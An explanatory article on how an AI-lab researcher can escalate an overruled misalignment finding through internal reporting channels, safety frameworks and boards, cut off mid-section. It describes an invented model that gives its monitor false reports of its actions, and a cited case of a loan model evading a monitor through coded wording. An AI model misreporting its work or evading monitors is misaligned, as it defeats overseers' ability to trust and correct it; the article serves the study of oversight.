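# How an AI researcher can escalate a misalignment finding that company leadership has overruled

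## What it means for a misalignment finding to be overruled

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and employ researchers to check whether those models behave as intended. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misalignment finding is evidence, drawn from the model's behaviour or internal workings, that it does this or hides unintended conduct.

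Managers and executives, not the researcher who makes a misalignment finding, usually decide what to do about it. They overrule the finding when they reject the evidence, judge it irrelevant to anything the company has committed to, or accept it and go ahead anyway. Sometimes they will be right to, because researchers make mistakes and a company that stopped for every alarming correlation would release nothing. But they have a commercial interest in the answer, and hardly anyone else can check it. The researcher lacks an outside judge, meaning a person or body that is independent of the developer, can see the evidence, is competent to weigh it, and can reach a conclusion that has consequences.

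### A running example

The following case is invented. A developer is about to release a model that its own staff already use. After each task, the model sends a report of its actions to a monitor, a separate program that checks its work. A researcher takes 1,000 logged tasks from the staff's ordinary use, compares each report with the log, and finds that the model misreported its actions in 40. The researcher also looks at one of the model's internal features, a pattern of activity that specialists can measure and try to interpret.

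| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model misreported its actions | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Model reported accurately | 19 | 941 | 960 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

The researcher interprets this as concealment. Leadership replies that the feature tracks task difficulty and that the misreports are mistakes, and approves the release.

The feature was active in 34 of the 40 misreported tasks (85%) and in 19 of the other 960 (about 2%). A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, unless the researcher searched through thousands of features and kept the one that fitted best, in which case the rates need checking on fresh tasks. Despite the 85% rate, more than a third of the alarms would be false if the feature were used as an alarm, because the model reported accurately in 19 of the 53 tasks where the feature was active.

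The two rates don't show why the feature and the misreports occur together. The same table would result, without any concealment, if exactly 53 of the tasks were hard, the feature were active only on hard tasks, and the model garbled its report on 34 of the hard tasks and 6 of the easy ones. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to measure difficulty independently, say by how long each task takes an engineer, and then compare tasks of equal difficulty. If the feature still predicted misreports, leadership's explanation would be doubtful, though the researcher's would still need its own evidence. The direction of the errors matters too, because honest mistakes should make the model's work look worse than it was about as often as they make it look better.

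### Why the evidence stays open to dispute

The 40 misreports are behavioural evidence, since anyone with the logs can compare what the model did with what it told the monitor. The feature is interpretability evidence, which comes from inside the model. Researchers want interpretability evidence because a model that hides its aims well may behave just like an honest one. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a paper on strategic lying by language models, argues that without reliable tools for auditing a model's internals it is very hard to tell real alignment from good mimicry, and cites research that found signals of truth and falsehood in models' internal activity. But a feature comes without a label, so researchers name it by watching when it is active. If it is active on tasks that are both hard and misreported, they could reasonably name it after either the difficulty or the misreporting.

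*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the disagreement between "concealment" and "mistake" more precise. It defines strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome", which excludes being wrong or saying something false without intent to deceive. The paper borrows a scale from the study of animals, on which an opossum that plays dead deceives by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to react differently. Only the bluff is strategic, so calling a model's conduct strategic deception makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

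Smith and colleagues discuss a real case close to the invented one. Other researchers had trained a model to assess loan applications on data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model was hiding something. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or training may have left it with a reflex for harsher wording and no awareness of the reason. They would guess it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell.

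They recommend changing the circumstances and watching what happens. In the invented case, the researcher could repeat the tasks after telling the model that the monitor already holds the complete log. Mistakes should continue at roughly the same rate, while concealment should become rarer because it would no longer serve a purpose. The result could still be ambiguous, because a model that knows about the log may simply take more care. Prompts can also change a model's beliefs in ways the experimenter did not plan. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself rather than causing it to lie.

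Many published experiments on deception place a model in a fictional scene, for instance as a secret service agent whom the President is questioning about a security breach, and the model may just be playing the part. That objection largely doesn't apply to the researcher's finding, which comes from tasks in ordinary use. The best evidence would be the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a task. When that text states an intent to deceive, Smith and colleagues think the behavior can generally be labelled deceptive without ambiguity. The invented case contains no such statement, but that proves little, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

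They conclude more broadly that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label deceptive or honest, so nobody can properly test a deception detector. The researcher therefore has no validated detector to point to, but leadership also needs evidence for its claim that the feature measures difficulty.

### Who decides

A finding normally goes first to a research lead, who can ask for more experiments or drop the matter. If the finding is relevant to a release, it then goes to whoever runs the company's safety framework, the published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them.

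Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect Anthropic directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway.

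Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, which company leadership can approve or reject, while the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. The group may recommend approving a deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. Directors may therefore learn of a disputed finding only from the executives who overruled it. Anthropic's policy is somewhat better on this point, because the board also receives the internal feedback on each Risk Report, and a researcher's written objection could be sent with it.

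### Three different disputes

"Leadership disagreed" can describe three quite different quarrels, and each calls for a different sort of judge.

In the hypothetical case, the dispute appears to be about whether the finding is true: whether the model conceals its actions or makes mistakes on hard tasks. Only people who can examine the logs and the model, and preferably rerun the experiments, can answer that.

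Leadership might instead accept that the model concealed something but deny that this triggers any commitment. Safety frameworks began as promises to add certain safeguards if a model passed a certain threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that whether a model had passed a threshold was far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Those tests measured what a model can do, and it is probably even harder to set a threshold for a model's tendency to hide things.

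The frameworks' wording on misalignment gives leadership wide discretion. Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough of subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. At that threshold, the company plans to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their models will not commit such sabotage, which it expects to do itself but does not guarantee. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards, including through deception, under "Research Categories", outside the categories it tracks most closely. A finding of this tendency creates a duty only if the model has also reached a High or Critical level in a tracked area such as cybersecurity.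 OpenAI must then show that the safeguards work despite the tendency.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. The lowest covers deceptive behaviour in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios". The middle one requires, among other things, that a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. The invented model fits neither description well, because nobody prompted it to deceive and the researcher caught it 40 times. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and says that deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "a holistic judgment". It also says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and Anthropic took the same precaution over biology. An overruled researcher could fairly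 ask why a suspicion of concealment should not be treated with the same caution.

Or leadership may accept the finding and its relevance but go ahead because it thinks the risk is worth taking. Both companies provide for this. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI may deploy a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. In the invented case, leadership could say that misreports in 4% of tasks are tolerable as long as someone checks the logs. Having a scientist confirm the concealment would not answer that argument, which is about how much risk is acceptable and who may impose it on other people.

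The researcher therefore needs to know, preferably in writing, which of these grounds leadership relied on. A noncompliance report, a formal internal complaint that the company is not following its own framework, suits a dispute about commitments but is poorly suited to one about what a feature means.

### Protecting the speaker and judging the finding

Legal discussion of cases like this mostly concerns protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. This protection matters a great deal to the employee, but it does not determine whether the employee was right about the model. For example, California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone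 has broken the law.

Even if an employee wins a retaliation case outright, the finding could remain unresolved. Under the Californian standard, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what they report, so a researcher can be wrong about the model and still win. An employer can also lawfully fire someone whose finding is correct. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety employees, who say the company's stated reasons were pretexts. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Any ruling on the dismissals could depend entirely on the reasons for them.

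To find out whether a route leads to a judgment on the finding itself, it helps to ask five questions of it.

1. Can the researcher start it? Some reviews begin only when somebody else asks for them. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers sufficiently capable models and has heavy redactions, or when the Trust requests it. An individual researcher cannot order one.
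2. Is it independent of those who overruled the finding? An executive who approved the release is badly placed to hear the complaint about it. Outsiders can have ties too: Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.
3. Can it see the evidence? In the invented case that means the 1,000 logs and the measurements of the feature, and ideally the model itself. A source familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions.
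4. Is it competent to weigh it? A judge who takes 85% against 2% as proof of deceit will get the case wrong, and so will one who waves it away as a mere correlation. LawAI says California's agencies still need access to specialised expertise.
5. Can its conclusion change what the company does? A regulator's order can, and so can a board vote. A published criticism may or may not.

Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators are similar. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. They do not specify who may bring a dispute to the evaluator, and freedom to publish is weaker than the power to hold back a release.

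## Filing a report inside the company

When leadership overrules a researcher's finding, the researcher will usually file a formal report inside the company before going anywhere else. Colleagues can already see the model and its logs, so confidentiality is less of an obstacle than it would be with outsiders, but those colleagues work for the company that rejected the finding.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their procedures for internal reports. Anthropic's covers reports of noncompliance with its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's accepts any good-faith concern about the safety of its models, though its reviewers mainly check who made the decision and what information they had.

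### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic first published its policy on noncompliance reports in December 2025. It revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March, according to its update log. The log runs to late May 2026 and lists no later revision. Version 3.4 of the framework, from July, restates the main commitments.

An employee who suspects a breach can begin with an informal inquiry, which suits someone who only wants to know whether a rule covers their case. An inquiry does not count as a report, so the company's promise to investigate reports does not apply to it. An overruled researcher who goes no further may later find that there is no official record of a complaint.

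At Anthropic, a researcher can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The compliance team triages it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader investigates. The company commits to investigating promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and documenting both the report and the findings.

The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, including those that investigators did not substantiate. It receives prompt notice only if the company decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If an investigator rejects the researcher's report the day after a quarterly update, the directors may not hear of it for three months.

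In the December version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), and complaints about the officer's own conduct went to Anthropic's president. This account comes from *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for those companies to publish their reporting policies. The February revision added the informal inquiry and more reporting channels, and Anthropic now promises staff more than one possible recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients.

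That last change matters most to an overruled researcher, because the officer's jobs can conflict. Anthropic makes the same person responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, making judgment calls about what the framework means, and addressing reports that someone has broken it. An officer who approved the release could therefore end up deciding whether that approval broke the framework. Sending the report to someone else helps, but the framework does not require the recipient to be the one who investigates it.

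About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the framework's main procedures. The reviewers look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could presumably catch a failure to investigate a report, but not an investigation that reached the wrong conclusion.

### What a noncompliance report can't carry

The policy covers breaches of the framework, so it excludes most scientific disagreement. Some breaches are easy to establish by checking dates. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its policy's deadline. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. That fault was technical, but the company could still compare its staff's work with the policy's requirements.

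A researcher who reports only that the model is concealing its actions hasn't identified a requirement that anyone failed to meet. Leadership can misread the evidence and still follow every procedure.

Anthropic (2026) lists three channels for staff in the voluntary commitments on its transparency hub: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for sharing concerns and suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous line for suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A dispute over what a feature means fits best in the forum, but the hub mentions no duty to investigate posts there.

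The researcher also needs to identify which document the company may have breached. The noncompliance line is for breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary. Anthropic also has a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The framework covers sabotage and loss of control, among other risks. A misalignment finding could bear on both documents, but breaching the framework may also break the law. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other violations under policies it has not published.

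The second limit is that the policy tells reporters to leave out protected technical details. This matters little when the complaint is about a missed deadline, but the details of a misalignment finding may be the finding itself. In the invented case from the previous section, the researcher could probably write that an internal feature was active in 34 of the 40 tasks that the model misreported. But if the report didn't identify the feature, explain how it was measured or include the logs, the investigator would have to take the number on trust, and could not tell whether the researcher had tested one feature or searched through thousands.

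There are sensible reasons for both limits. Anthropic's stated reasons for withholding material from its Risk Reports include trade secrets, legal duties, privacy and the danger that someone could use the information to do harm. The same concerns apply to a hotline, especially as AIWI reports that Anthropic's runs on a tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX. A researcher could presumably reduce some of these concerns by telling the investigator where to find the data in the company's systems.

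The noncompliance policy covers only breaches. A compliance team can compare conduct with a written commitment, but it can't settle a dispute about interpretability. Anthropic expects staff to raise scientific objections earlier, when they criticise a draft Risk Report. This division is reasonable if that discussion was fair, but an overruled researcher may well think it wasn't, and the policy offers no second scientific opinion.

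### OpenAI's two tracks

Reports qualify more easily for OpenAI's channel. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include unsafe model behaviour, misleading outputs, gaps in alignment work and noncompliance with the *Preparedness Framework*. The hypothetical finding qualifies even if the researcher doesn't allege a breach.

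Employees, interns and contractors can use the channel. They can go to the Compliance team directly or use the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024 for staff who prefer to stay anonymous. Compliance can question an anonymous reporter through the line without learning who they are, which helps when a technical concern can't be understood from the first message. OpenAI's policy also lacks Anthropic's instruction to leave out protected details.

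The next steps depend on how Compliance classifies the report. If it alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days, checks the assigned team for conflicts of interest, and appoints an investigator. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or policy. The reporter should normally get an update within 30 days.

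If the report raises an AI safety concern, Compliance reviews it with "relevant subject matter experts" to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision "based on sufficient information". They may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They may also conclude that it is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already made. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets out the deadlines and the conflict-of-interest check only for misconduct reports.

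An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, and so does any violation of the law. Accidentally failing to follow the *Preparedness Framework* is listed only as a safety concern. An overruled researcher should therefore get an investigator if they can show that an executive knowingly skipped a required test, but will get a review if they can show only that the executive misunderstood the test.

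OpenAI explains this design more fully than Anthropic does. It says resolving a safety concern can be "a high context endeavor", so discussion among the people doing the work is often best. It also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

A decision can pass all three tests and still be wrong about the model. Leadership in the invented case could sincerely believe the feature tracks difficulty, reason well from that belief and debate it at length, even if nobody had measured difficulty. The advice is still fair to give colleagues, since a company cannot reopen every argument that somebody lost.

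In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. By its preliminary count, OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. The remaining gaps are the ones most likely to hurt an overruled researcher. AIWI found no appeal for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. It could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives, or whether the subject matter experts come from inside the company. If they do, they may be the same people who advised leadership on the original decision.

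OpenAI distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid except in legally protected disclosures. It said the three safety employees it dismissed in 2026 had acted "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

### Who handles safety risks at OpenAI now

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also changed who would normally hear such a concern. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. On 18 August, a spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team.

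The two accounts differ less than this suggests, because in both, senior staff take responsibility for separate subjects. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

TNW points out that no single team now has the whole picture, but it also gives the case for the change. Warnings can sit in a file at a central risk team, while specialists inside the engineering teams are closer to the models. For a misalignment finding, the more immediate worry is that the spokesperson named no leader for deception or concealment. That may only reflect what TNW asked about, and Jain's responsibility for safety presumably covers both. Still, a researcher with evidence of concealment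 would have a less obvious person to approach first than one with evidence about biological weapons.

Under the January policy, Compliance receives escalated safety concerns and decides which experts to consult, so the formal channel did not depend on the Preparedness team. After the reorganisation, the experts Compliance consults may well be the subject leaders under Jain or their staff.

### The other developers

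Much less is public about the rest of the industry. AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Its assessment did not cover Microsoft.

| Developer | Who may use the channel | What it covers | Who investigates | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (noncompliance line) | Staff | Suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader | None in the framework |
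| OpenAI (misconduct) | Employees, interns, contractors | Violations of law or policy | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | None in the policy |
| OpenAI (AI safety concerns) | Employees, interns, contractors | Any good-faith concern about risk of harm | Compliance reviews with experts; no formal investigation | None in the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
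| Meta | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Microsoft | Not assessed by AIWI | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

A company may have a reporting policy that it hasn't published, and SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Reporting channels can vary widely between companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers from AI companies about their safety practices, one developer listed only two routes for reports, its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another listed both of those plus a board member or committee, its compliance and legal officers, and an independent third party. A misalignment finding sent only to human resources is unlikely to reach anyone who can assess it.

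Staff can read their own employer's policy whether or not it is published. If it is published, outsiders can also compare its rules with those of other companies, and a researcher can consult a lawyer about it without first having to decide whether it is confidential.

### Whether internal hotlines work

Most research on hotlines covers ordinary companies and ordinary misconduct. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by making inquiries to them. About a fifth had some impediment to reporting, such as a line that did not work. His test concerned whether people could submit a report, which is the easy part for a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI.

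*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) compares the volume of internal reports at American public companies with their later legal trouble. It uses more than a million reports from NAVEX, which supplies the tool Anthropic uses. An increase of one standard deviation in use of these systems was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over three years.

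They suggest that heavy use of a hotline may be a good sign, because employees expect management to act on what they report. The study can't establish that the hotlines caused the difference, since a well-managed company might attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits. It also measures success by legal costs. An accounting fraud tends to end up in court, whereas a company that wrongly dismisses evidence of concealment by a model may face no lawsuit until the model does damage.

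Evidence on what happens to people who report internally is more discouraging but harder to interpret. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which pays people for information about securities violations. In 2021, 75% of the successful cases came from insiders who had first reported internally. Such insiders also accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

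An employer can only punish a reporter it knows about, and many people who go straight to a regulator never become known to their employer. The two percentages therefore don't show that internal reporting itself leads to punishment. They also describe different groups, so they can't be combined into a rate of retaliation, and they leave out employees who reported internally, got the problem fixed and never contacted the SEC. They still give a researcher good reason to see an independent lawyer before filing, as AIWI advises.

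There is little comparable evidence from AI companies. AIWI's campaign statement, *Call on AI Companies*, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One said of the procedures that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Anthropic's informal inquiry might help such a person, although they would still have to ask somebody. The interviews show that this distrust exists but not how common it is, and AIWI was arguing for publication.

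A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University may eventually give a better idea. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026. The questions cover what concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels they use. The design protects respondents well, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI tries to exclude impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Because people choose whether to take part, the survey will not give a reliable estimate of how many employees distrust their hotline.

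Some insiders have bypassed internal channels or given up on them. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. This count does not measure how often internal reports succeed, because concerns that companies resolve quietly never reach the news.

### Filing the invented finding

Suppose first that the developer in the invented case has the same rules as Anthropic. In a first draft, the researcher would naturally argue that the model is concealing its actions from the monitor and that leadership has mistaken the concealment for error. That draft names no commitment that anyone broke, so the compliance team would have good grounds to send it back to the research discussion the researcher has already lost.

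A stronger second draft could leave out concealment. Anthropic says its Risk Reports will document alignment evaluations, their results and, "as appropriate", other evidence it considered. It says the reports will also discuss how effective its safeguards are. If the latest report presents the monitor as a safeguard without mentioning that the model gave it false accounts in 40 of 1,000 tasks, the researcher can allege that the company omitted something the framework required. Leadership accepts that the model gave these false accounts and disputes only the cause, so the researcher doesn't need interpretability evidence to make the complaint and can probably state it without protected details.

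There may be no suitable Risk Report to complain about. Anthropic does not publish one with each release, and a report need not cover a model that only staff use unless the company decides that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of earlier models. If the report exists, the investigator must decide whether the omission was "appropriate". The Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report and also interprets the framework, so the complaint may concern the officer's conduct. If it does, the researcher should say so plainly, because a board member must then receive the complaint.

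Even a fully successful report would have a modest effect. Anthropic might add a sentence to the Risk Report saying that the model misreported its actions in 4% of sampled tasks, which the company attributes to task difficulty. That would correct the omission, and the investigator could close the case as substantiated without anyone having compared tasks of equal difficulty to test that explanation.

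Under OpenAI's rules, the researcher could file the original finding as an AI safety concern, with the table attached. The most promising argument would be that the decision makers lacked sufficient information because they relied on an untested explanation about difficulty. If Compliance and its experts agreed, they could send the concern to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, and someone might then run the comparison.

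But Compliance could also find that the right executives had seen the table, heard the objection and preferred their own explanation. It would then tell the researcher that the review was over. Under the policy, Compliance decides whether to involve the board's committee, so a researcher who still wanted the directors to see the finding would have to approach them some other way.

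## Taking the finding to the board

A company's board supervises its executives and can replace the chief executive, so it outranks the people who overruled the researcher. Any employee can write to a director, but the letter's usefulness depends on whether the director has to act on it and can understand it without help from the same executives.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board safety committee has the strongest formal powers of any in the industry. In October 2025 the company turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for a set of commitments. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, under the memorandum with California, the Safety and Security Committee can require changes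 to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

This power helps an overruled researcher because the committee can stop the release even if leadership replies that the finding crosses no threshold. The undertakings also help when leadership accepts the finding but thinks the risk is worth taking. On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors may consider only its mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, so they could not properly defend the release by arguing that a delay would cost too much.

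The committee is also better able than most to understand the evidence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Stokel-Walker notes that Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, which separates him from the commercial business. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center and was once a trustee at Anthropic. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer. Either man would probably ask whether the researcher in the invented case had tested one feature or thousands.

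Getting the finding to the committee is difficult. AIWI found no direct route from staff to the committee, and OpenAI's Compliance team decides which safety concerns to pass on. OpenAI has not publicly described any technical staff of the committee's own, although it said in 2024 that it would retain outside experts to support the committee. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has ever reversed a management decision. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had halted or altered a release, he declined to say, citing confidentiality.

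Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she worries about this overlap. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she said.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

Anthropic divides power over its board between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

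The majority can be thinner than it looks. In early October 2026 one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, as loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, two of whom were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties. If the board had split evenly over a decision he had made to release a model, he could have settled the matter himself. (Loops expected Anthropic to amend those rules before it listed.)

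The Trust is a poor place to send a disputed finding. It can usefully request an outside review of a Risk Report, but its main power is over who sits on the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*) and would have to act through the directors it elects. Its trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Employees have a special class of share for this purpose, so a researcher at Anthropic may have a small vote on the company's structure but no recognised way to bring the trustees a technical objection.

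The board itself is more promising. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan will know how people inside a company argue over whether a product is safe enough to sell. Neither man specializes in machine learning, so they would need someone to explain what a feature is and why it is hard to interpret. The only noncompliance reports that Anthropic's reporting policy guarantees will reach a director are those about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct.

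It is also unclear how much say the board has over releases. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on such questions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing does show who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. Both could be right, because Anthropic's safety framework leaves the decision to two executives, though the directors could still overrule them once they heard of it.

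### Google, Meta and the White House accord

Neither Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, nor Meta has a board committee known mainly for the safety of frontier models. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, serious cases go to internal councils of executives and senior staff. To settle a shareholder lawsuit about competition law, Alphabet agreed in 2025 to set up a separate board committee on risk and compliance. Meta's directors oversee risk mainly through an audit committee and a committee on privacy and product compliance. A researcher could write to any director at either company, but no published procedure obliges directors to consider a scientific dispute about a model.

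A federal rule that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s requires listed companies to give employees one route to the board. The audit committee must set up a confidential and anonymous way for staff to complain about accounting or auditing. The rule doesn't cover misalignment findings, so it mostly shows that a direct line to directors is workable when lawmakers want one.

In September 2026, six AI companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that might eventually provide something closer. It commits each company to give an independent board committee oversight of the controls on its models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, under which the committee receives reports from the teams operating the controls and from internal and external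 auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify. The controls must cover the models' alignment as well as their capabilities.

The invented finding fits this wording well because, whatever caused the misreports, the monitoring was not working as intended. But the committee hears from teams and auditors, and an individual whose team leader disagrees has no right to be heard. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no new law. The accord's text does not define "independent".

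| Body | What it can do | Direct route for staff | Technical staff of its own | Known to have reversed management on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safety changes; halt a release | None published | None known | Chair declined to say |
| Anthropic's board | Overrule or replace executives | Only for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | None known | No public case |
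| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a board majority; request outside review of a Risk Report | None published | None known | No public case |
| Alphabet's and Meta's boards | Overrule or replace executives | Accounting and auditing complaints | None known | No public case |
| Committees under the White House accord | Oversee controls; see that problems are remedied | None in the accord | Reports from company teams and auditors | Too recent to judge |

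### What a written warning does to directors

Directors who receive a warning in writing can't later claim they weren't told. If a disaster follows, this can matter a great deal under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

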